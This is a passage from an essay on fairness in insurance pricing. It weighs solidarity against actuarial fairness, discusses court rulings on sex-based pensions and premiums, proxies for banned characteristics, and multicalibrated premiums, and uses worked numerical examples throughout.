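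Solidarity is less closely linked to independence than actuarial fairness is to calibration, because independence rules out systematic price differences between places but allows arbitrary ones within each place. An insurer could draw lots, charging half of the drivers in each place 500 euros and the other half 1,500. Premiums would then be independent of where people park, but charging some drivers three times as much as others is hardly solidarity.

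Fröhlich and Williamson suggest a more selective rule. Someone first separates the features drivers should answer for from those they shouldn't. Among drivers who are alike in the first group of features, premiums must then be independent of the second. If speeding fines were in the first group and parking place in the second, city and country drivers with no fines would face the same range of premiums. The rule makes sorting the features an explicit moral judgement, which Fröhlich and Williamson don't think engineers should make alone.

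### Whether a driver has an expected loss of her own

Actuarial fairness seems to presuppose that each driver has an expected loss for her premium to match. Abraham rejected this, writing that "No one has a true expected loss". The French historian of insurance François Ewald also rejected it in 1991, in a passage that Fröhlich and Williamson quote: "Strictly speaking there is no such thing as an individual risk". In his view, a risk becomes calculable only when an insurer spreads it over a population, and the insurer creates that population by choosing whom to include.

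Ewald's view comes from his history of the welfare state. Liberal thinkers of the nineteenth century usually blamed an accident on somebody's lack of foresight, and courts had to determine who was at fault. Between about 1870 and 1910, industrial accidents became much more common, and their yearly totals were so regular that blaming individuals seemed misguided. A factory owner could predict roughly how many workers would lose a hand, but nobody could predict which ones. Since no worker knew better than the others who would be injured, equal contributions seemed fair.

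*Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020), by Laurence Barry, traces what happened next through the proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. Over the twentieth century, its members gradually came to see fairness as the scientific adjustment of premiums to "individual risks". Barry argues that this replaced an ideal of solidarity with the correctness of a calculation, and that big data has furthered this change. According to Fröhlich and Williamson, who draw on her work, actuaries understood actuarial fairness as a matter of groups until roughly the 1970s. Campaigners then objected to pricing by group averages, especially for women, and asked insurers to assess people individually. Insurers responded by collecting more detailed data, which weakened the remaining subsidies.

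Barry and Sylvestre Frezal, as Fröhlich and Williamson report, also criticize actuarial fairness more directly, for wrongly treating the insurer's average cost as the individual's fair price. An insurer with 500 city drivers will pay out about 750,000 euros a year, so 1,500 euros a head is a sensible figure for its accounts. But each driver loses either 10,000 euros or nothing in a given year. Even if her chance of a loss stayed at 15% for forty years, her average yearly loss would typically differ from 1,500 euros by about 565.

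This is a persuasive criticism of the claim that 1,500 euros is simply what she costs, but it doesn't show that she should pay 1,000, which is also an average over other people. If nobody has a true expected loss, the country driver can't complain that a flat premium charges her more than her own risk, but she can still point out that drivers who park where she does claim a third as often. Fröhlich and Williamson draw a more modest conclusion from the reference class problem. They suggest treating a reference class as a class of solidarity, which makes the choice of class openly a moral one. The members of such a class have agreed, or been told, to regard one another's accidents as something that could have happened to any of them.

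Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, think both sides wrongly assume that each person has an objective risk, which a fair price either should or should not reflect. They propose that a price is fair if customer and insurer agree on it while equally uncertain about the insured event. In their view, estimates of risk are partly social conventions. They note that even in life insurance, where the statistics are unusually good, forecasts of Japanese women's life expectancy in 2070 differ by eleven years. Regulators narrow such differences by limiting which methods and facts companies may use, so that customers can compare prices without being experts.

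Their account explains well why it is unfair for either party to hide what it knows, but it is less helpful to the city driver. She and the insurer may be equally uncertain about whether she will crash, and she may agree to pay 1,500 euros because she needs the car to get to work and every company charges the same. If a regulator had forbidden insurers to ask about parking, she would have agreed to 1,000. Both prices seem to pass the test, and the regulator's decision determines which one she pays.

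### The actuaries' reply

Actuaries can defend risk classes without claiming that anyone has a true risk. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011), a class is a practical way of estimating costs. The insurer groups people it believes have similar chances of a loss and observes what happens to them. The actuary has to balance how similar the members of a class are against how much data the class provides, as with Reichenbach's narrowest reliable class. The Academy uses *individual equity* to mean that prices are reasonably proportional to the expected costs estimated in this way.

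The Academy judges an insurance system by whether cover is widely available, whether people find the terms acceptable and whether the system can keep its promises. Its strongest argument is that premiums that follow expected costs help make cover available, because they give a company a reason to insure everybody, including people who are likely to cost a lot. A rule that protects high-risk people from high premiums can give companies a motive to avoid them. Under a flat tariff of 1,000 euros, for example, the insurer expects to lose 500 euros on every city driver. It will be tempted to close its city offices, advertise only in the country and answer city drivers' letters slowly. City drivers may then be entitled to a fair price but unable to get a policy.

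Insurers' temptation to favour country drivers depends only on averages, so sceptics' arguments about probability and individual risk don't remove it. But governments could deal with it through a fund that collected 500 euros for each country driver a company insured and paid out 500 for each city driver, making both equally profitable at a flat price. The Academy concedes that a system can succeed without individual equity, provided that its designers take more care over the terms and check more often that it is working. It also acknowledges that people mean different things by fairness, and that a system meant to make cover affordable to all may need prices that don't follow expected cost.

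So the reply explains why competing insurers classify their customers and why a government that wants a flat premium has to do more than order one. But it doesn't show that the country drivers would be wronged if the government did everything necessary to make a flat premium work.

### What a larger pool saves

The discussion so far has assumed that one driver's discount must be another's surcharge. Donahue and Barocas show that this isn't quite true. An insurer that charges only the expected cost will collect too little in about half of all years, so it needs a safety margin. They consider an insurer that adds twice the standard deviation of total claims, which leaves roughly a 2% chance of a shortfall. For $n_L$ low-risk customers with probability $r_L$, $n_H$ high-risk customers with probability $r_H$, and a loss of $V$, the insurer has to collect

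$$V\left(n_L r_L + n_H r_H + 2\sqrt{n_L r_L(1-r_L) + n_H r_H(1-r_H)}\right).$$

One big pool needs a smaller margin than two separate pools combined, because its margin depends on the square root of the summed variances. The saving can be large enough for both groups to pay less under a flat premium. Suppose 500 people each have a 2% chance of losing $1,000 and another 500 each have a 2.5% chance. In separate pools, each person would pay $32.52 in the first group and $38.96 in the second. In a single pool, everyone can pay $31.88.

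If the high-risk group has a 4% chance instead, the flat premium is $40.77. High-risk members still benefit, since they would pay $57.53 on their own, but low-risk members would do better to leave. Donahue and Barocas therefore work out the largest subsidy that gives low-risk members no reason to leave. Low-risk members pay what they would in a pool of their own, and high-risk members receive the entire saving from pooling the two groups. For the thousand drivers, this method gives the following premiums in euros.

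| | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pools | 695 | 1,819 |
| One pool, flat premium | 1,187 | 1,187 |
| One pool, largest stable subsidy | 695 | 1,679 |

City drivers save 140 euros without anyone else paying more, compared with 632 euros under the flat premium. The saving per person shrinks as the pool grows, and would be only 14 euros with 100,000 drivers in the same proportions. Pool size can therefore reduce the conflict between solidarity and actuarial fairness where pools are small or risks are similar, but a big motor insurer has little to gain from it.

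Donahue and Barocas also found an awkward consequence for actuarial fairness. Suppose premiums are roughly proportional to risk. In their example, the low-risk group then pays $28.36 when the others have a 2.5% chance of a loss, and only $27.28 when the others have a 4% chance, because riskier members take on more of the safety margin. They prove that any tariff that covers the costs and gives nobody a reason to leave makes people want riskier partners. People often defend actuarial fairness as a way to encourage caution, and it does encourage each driver to be careful herself. It also gives her a small reason to hope that the others are not. (Donahue and Barocas assume that people can't change their own risk, and they leave out health insurance, which many societies treat as a right.)

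### Premiums between the two principles

Few people seem to want either principle in its pure form. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, cite evidence that the public accepts some subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk, and they offer a method for setting its size. The insurer first sorts customers into risk classes using ordinary rating variables. Within each class, people may still differ in some sensitive attribute that a regulator wants to limit. A tariff is *α-fair* if, in every class,

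$$\frac{\text{lowest premium}}{\text{highest premium}} \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ there is no limit, so prices can follow expected cost exactly, while with $\alpha = 1$ everyone in the class pays the same. Premiums from each class must also at least cover that class's expected losses. Among the tariffs that meet both conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest mean squared distance from actual losses.

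Suppose all thousand drivers are in one class and parking place is the sensitive attribute. If α is a third or less, the premiums stay at 500 and 1,500 euros. If α is a half, they become 700 and 1,400. These average 1,050 euros, so the insurer collects 50,000 euros more than it expects to pay out. The solvency condition allows this because it sets a minimum and no maximum. Premiums of 667 and 1,333 euros would have the same ratio and bring in exactly the million euros the insurer expects to pay out. Zhang and colleagues say that users can add a profit target for the whole portfolio, and a regulator would be wise to require one.

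The method has the advantage of letting regulators debate a value for α instead of choosing between two broad principles. But α limits premium differences only within a class. If the regulator treats parking place as an ordinary rating variable, country and city drivers belong to different classes, and their premiums remain 500 and 1,500 euros even when α is 1.

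## Which differences between people may change what they pay

A regulator who limits how much premiums may vary must still decide whether insurers may charge drivers differently based on where they park. Every pool requires decisions like this, and each one raises some people's bills and lowers others'. Courts have argued most about sex, because women live longer than men on average and so tend to cost pension funds more and life insurers less.

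### Women's pensions in the American courts

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women, and paid the same monthly pension to men and women with the same salary and service. Because the average woman would draw her pension for a few years longer, the department made women contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

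Both sides accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But Justice John Paul Stevens, in the majority opinion, wrote that many women die sooner than the average man. Such a woman would have received smaller paychecks throughout her career with no compensating benefit in retirement. He compared her to a tall woman whom an employer rejects for a job that requires height because most women are too short.

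The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. If men and women earned the same and the 14.84% matched the extra cost, a common rate would have raised men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by nearly 11%. Stevens thought the true subsidy might be smaller, since men's wives tend to outlive them and could collect survivors' benefits. He also pointed out that group insurance is full of subsidies, and that "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other." In one American study, 20-year-old men could expect to live to 60.6 if divorced and 70.9 if married, yet the department ignored marital status. It also charged both sexes the same for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

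Justice Harry Blackmun raised the actuarial objection that an employer can measure an applicant's height, but nobody can find out in advance when an employee will die. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, added that sex stands in for all the unknown causes of women's longer lives. He thought a fund that relied on it was treating women "as individually as it is possible to do".

The objection is right that the department had no individual lifespans to use instead. Taken alone, Stevens's point about individuals would also rule out every risk class, including age. Of the 500 city drivers, 425 make no claim, and each of them could say that the generalisation about city drivers doesn't fit her. The statute's list of characteristics limits the argument. Stevens noted that actuaries could also find differences by race, since a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite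 baby 65.9. Few people would accept a pension fund that charged white employees more for this reason, however accurate its tables. The comparison with race is his stronger argument because it assumes that the statistics are correct.

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the reverse arrangement, in which men and women paid in the same amounts but women received less each month. Arizona let its employees put part of their pay into a retirement plan and choose among insurance companies the state had selected. All of these companies used separate tables for men and women, and none of the tables accounted for smoking, weight or medical history. According to Education Week (1983), Nathalie Norris, a state employee, would receive $320 a month for life, while a man who had invested the same amount would receive $354.

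Arizona argued that the two pensions were worth the same. Ignoring interest, $320 a month for 22 years comes to about as much as $354 a month for 20. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that this is true only if one uses sex to predict how long Norris will live, which the law forbids. An employer could defend separate tables for each race in the same way. The court ruled against Arizona, but only for pensions earned from contributions made after the ruling.

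Four justices dissented on whether the plan was unlawful. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for them that insurers can predict deaths only for groups, and that sex is an inexpensive, stable and easily checked way to form those groups. He cited a government estimate that equal pensions would cost at least $85 million a year nationally, and between $428 million and $676 million if insurers had to raise women's pensions to the level of men's. Arizona had already stopped offering lifetime pensions after losing in a lower court. Marshall pointed out that two insurers were selling annuities on equal terms, so equal treatment was at least feasible. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, stressed that the law covers only employment. An insurer selling a policy directly to Norris could still have used her sex to price it.

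### Unisex premiums in the European Union

European law also applies to private insurers. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women in new contracts, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. According to Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization*, the men were paying more for life insurance than women of the same age and health.

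The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive's purpose is unisex premiums and that it is based on the premise that men and women are comparable for insurance purposes. It found that an exception with no end date works against that purpose and is incompatible with the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

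The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had gone further. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reported her view that only clearly demonstrable biological differences, not statistics about risk, could justify treating the sexes differently. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) also observed that the exception was open only to countries without an existing unisex rule. The same policy could therefore depend on sex in one member state but not in another, which she found hard to describe as equal treatment.

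Schanze objects that the judges removed the exception without examining the rule. Men are a significantly higher risk for life insurers, so the dispute was over whether men and women are comparable. He is right that the court accepted the directive's premise that they are, without arguing for it. But this weakens the court's reasoning more than its result, which the court could have defended with the American comparison between sex and race.

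Schanze's evidence on prices is thin. He cites a German newspaper report from January 2013, three weeks after the ban took effect, with the headline "More expensive for all" (in translation). The report described a study in which the sex that used to pay more saved little, while the other sometimes faced dramatic increases. Prices from the first weeks are not enough to distinguish a lasting effect of the ban from insurers' initial caution, or from the extra profit Schanze suspects they took.

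A ban on pricing by sex can raise average prices even if insurers make no extra profit. This can happen through adverse selection if some women find the common price for life insurance too high and drop their cover.

### Paying for what one controls

Many people would say that customers should pay only for the risks they control. This rule would forbid pricing by sex and allow pricing by speeding fines, but it is harder to apply in other cases. Jorgensen proposed a similar condition for predicting crime.

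Smoking is the standard example of a chosen risk, but most smokers start young and nicotine is addictive, so a smoker of fifty may have little control over a habit she took up at sixteen. A pension fund that charged people for the effects of their choices would also, oddly, charge smokers less, because they die younger. Stevens remarked in *Manhart* that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespan between men and women. If so, the Los Angeles fund was charging women more partly because they smoked less.

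People acquire HIV at birth, through transfusions, from partners who lied to them, or by taking a risk they understood. A life insurer that applied the control principle would have to ask each applicant with HIV how they were infected and judge the answer. Even someone who had knowingly taken the risk could reasonably resent the question. She can't undo the infection, but she can take treatment that gives many patients a nearly normal life expectancy. A price based on whether she keeps to her treatment would fit the principle better than one based on the infection.

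If people should pay more only for risks they choose, insurers shouldn't charge more for an inherited disease, because nobody chooses their genes. How far this ban should extend is less clear, because genes also affect how easily people become addicted and how much they eat. A ban also lets people who know they carry a dangerous gene buy extra cover at the ordinary price. An American law of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but it doesn't cover life insurance.

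Telematics devices, which record how a car moves, seem to fit the principle best, because a careful driver in the city could use one to show that she is careful. But if the insurer also counts night driving and sharp braking, a nurse pays more because she works night shifts, and a driver in heavy traffic pays more because other people's mistakes force him to brake.

The nurse chooses to drive at three in the morning, so in one sense she is responsible for the extra risk, but whether an insurer may hold her responsible by charging her more is a separate question. The European directive forbids insurers to charge more because of pregnancy and maternity, although many people choose to have children. Lawmakers could accept that this is often a choice and still decide that others should share its cost. People can also change their religion, yet the Civil Rights Act protects it alongside race and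 sex. Young drivers, however, pay more because of their age, which they can't change. This may be acceptable for a reason unrelated to control, which is that everybody is young once and the difference evens out over a lifetime.

Whether someone has control is itself partly a moral judgement. The city driver could move to the country or sell her car. Anyone who says she has no real control over where she parks means that it would be unreasonable to expect her to give up her home or her job for a cheaper premium, and someone who thought it reasonable would say she does have control. The principle therefore depends on a judgement about which sacrifices to expect of people, and can't replace it.

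### Proxies

An insurer can obey a ban on using sex and still charge men and women different amounts on average. Suppose its customers are 500 men, who have a 15% chance of a claim, and 500 women, who have a 5% chance. The colour of a car has no effect on accidents, but 400 of the men and 100 of the women drive red cars, and everyone else drives a blue one. If the insurer drops sex $S$ and uses colour $X$, its best prediction for a given colour is

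$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_s E[Y \mid X=x, S=s]\; P(S=s \mid X=x).$$

The last factor is a guess at the driver's sex from the colour of the car. The formula gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13% for red cars and 7% for blue cars. At 10,000 euros a claim, the premiums are 1,300 and 700 euros. Men pay 1,180 euros on average and women 820. Dropping sex has cut the gap from 1,000 euros to 360, but the hundred women with red cars now pay 1,300 euros each, up from 500. Colour is a *proxy* for sex here. Real insurers can often make a much better guess by combining many features that are each slightly informative about a customer.

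Denuit and colleagues explain that European guidelines let an insurer use a true risk factor even if it is correlated with sex, such as the distance someone drives or the power of the car. The insurer may not use a feature that is correlated with sex but has no effect on claims, like colour in the example. Real features often predict claims in both ways. A powerful engine may cause accidents and also indicate that the driver is probably a man, in which case its surcharge reflects both the engine's effect and the driver's likely sex.

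An insurer can remove the guess about sex by including sex when it estimates claims, then averaging the estimates for men and women, weighted by each sex's share of the whole portfolio. In the example, this gives 10% for both colours. To do this, the insurer has to record customers' sex, even though it is forbidden to base prices on it.

### Equal value for the same premium

Where the law allows an insurer to use a sensitive characteristic, the insurer may still have to show that it does so fairly. Denuit and colleagues adopt a version of sufficiency that Baumann and Loi defended in 2023. Under this standard, among people who pay the same premium, average expected claims should be the same in every group.

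1. Private insurance is an exchange for mutual advantage. Customers share the cost of bad luck but have no duty to subsidise people at higher risk.
2. Independence would require such a subsidy whenever groups differ in average risk, so it is the wrong standard.
3. Separation compares people who turned out to have the same claims. But people buy insurance so that the price will not depend on who turns out to have the accident.
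4. What a customer gets for her premium is the expected payment of her losses. If men who pay $800 have twice the expected claims of women who pay $800, they get twice as much for their money. A baker who sold men twice as much bread for the same price would be discriminating against women.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Baumann and Loi state as an assumption. It doesn't apply to a scheme that a government sets up to share differences in risk.

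The fourth step conflicts with the court rulings. Arizona essentially argued in *Norris* that men and women received equal expected value for equal contributions. Under unisex pricing, the same pension contribution buys women a larger expected total, because they draw the pension for longer on average, and the same life insurance premium buys men a larger expected payout. By Baumann and Loi's standard, the American ruling was therefore unfair to men and the European ruling was unfair to women.

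The two sides disagree about what the customer is buying. If it is an expected total of payments, that total is an average over a group that somebody has chosen. Norris could say that she bought a monthly income and that hers was $34 smaller than a man's. Baumann and Loi accept that nobody can measure an individual's risk, and they leave the choice of groups to society's moral views. Their argument therefore explains what fairness between two groups would mean in a private market, but it can't establish that insurers may divide people by sex.

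### Multicalibrated premiums and legal bans

Denuit and colleagues strengthen the standard to calibration within groups, so that each group's average claims must equal the premium. A premium $\pi(X)$ is *multicalibrated* for a characteristic $S$ if

$$E[Y \mid \pi(X)=p,\; S=s] = p \quad \text{for every price } p \text{ and every group } s.$$

They tested the idea on 677,991 French motor policies, with 60% used to fit the models, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Vehicle age, in three bands, served as the sensitive characteristic. The baseline was a standard statistical model, which set premiums too low for the riskiest policies. One correction calibrated it at each price (*autocalibration*). Another calibrated it at each price within each band, repeating small adjustments much as the multicalibration algorithm does. Where a band had few policies at some price, the method relied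 more on the average error of everyone at that price, so that a few accidents would not change the premium much.

| Premium | Deviance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Autocalibrated | 33,883 | 0.724 |
| Multicalibrated | 33,780 | 0.688 |

A lower deviance means that predicted claim numbers fit the actual ones better, and a higher Gini coefficient means that the premiums better separate risky policies from safe ones. Denuit and colleagues conclude that multicalibration improves a premium, whereas imposing fairness usually makes predictions worse.

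The table supports this only in part. About 96% of the fall in deviance came from ordinary calibration, and the further step slightly worsened the separation of risks. With exact vehicle age instead of three age bands, the further step lowered the deviance by only 11 points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the baseline model already used vehicle age. If it didn't, some of the improvement may come from giving the model more information.

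Their theoretical result matters more for law. Suppose a ban keeps $S$ out of the premium. The correction that would make the premium multicalibrated replaces each price with $E[Y \mid \pi(X), S]$, which usually differs between groups and so breaks the ban. The premium can satisfy both requirements only if

$$E[Y \mid \pi(X), S] = E[Y \mid \pi(X)],$$

which means that among people who pay the same price, the characteristic makes no further difference to expected claims.

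Suppose an insurer may not set prices by sex, but charges customers 1,500 euros if their mileage is high and 500 if it is low. Its high-mileage customers are 300 men and 100 women, and its low-mileage customers are 200 men and 400 women.

| High-mileage drivers | Men's claim rate | Women's claim rate | Overall | Multicalibrated for sex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage explains the whole difference | 15% | 15% | 15% | yes |
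| Mileage explains part of it | 17% | 9% | 15% | no |

In both cases, low-mileage drivers of either sex have a claim rate of 5%. In the first case, the tariff meets both requirements, even though men pay 1,100 euros on average and women 700. In the second, men who pay 1,500 euros cost the insurer 1,700, while women who pay the same cost it 900. To correct this, the insurer would have to charge high-mileage men and women different prices, which the ban forbids. Its only alternative would be to find another permitted factor, such as recorded speed, that explained the remaining difference.

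Denuit and colleagues conclude that their condition, multicalibration, is useful only for characteristics that an insurer may use. An insurer usually cannot comply with a law that bans a characteristic and also requires multicalibration for it. When the characteristic is sex, the ban protects a man and a woman who are alike in every other recorded respect by making their premiums equal, while multicalibration protects high-mileage women as a group from paying for the men's claims.

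### Rules for insurers' models

Legislatures have chosen differently between these aims. When the court decided *Norris*, most American states prohibited "unfair discrimination" between individuals in the same class, but Powell noted that most of these states considered sound sex-based tables fair. Thirty years later, Schanze found that only Montana banned the use of sex in every kind of insurance.

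More recent laws address predictive models directly. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit records, and of models that rely on it. Insurers may not use data or models that are correlated with race, sex, disability or certain other characteristics if the use harms the group in question disproportionately and the harm exceeds what their link to losses and costs can reasonably justify. An insurer could therefore defend a factor that raises one group's premiums by showing that it predicts claims well enough.

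The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. For these systems, the act requires bias checks on data and human oversight. It does not classify motor insurance systems this way, so these requirements would not apply to a model that set premiums for the thousand drivers.
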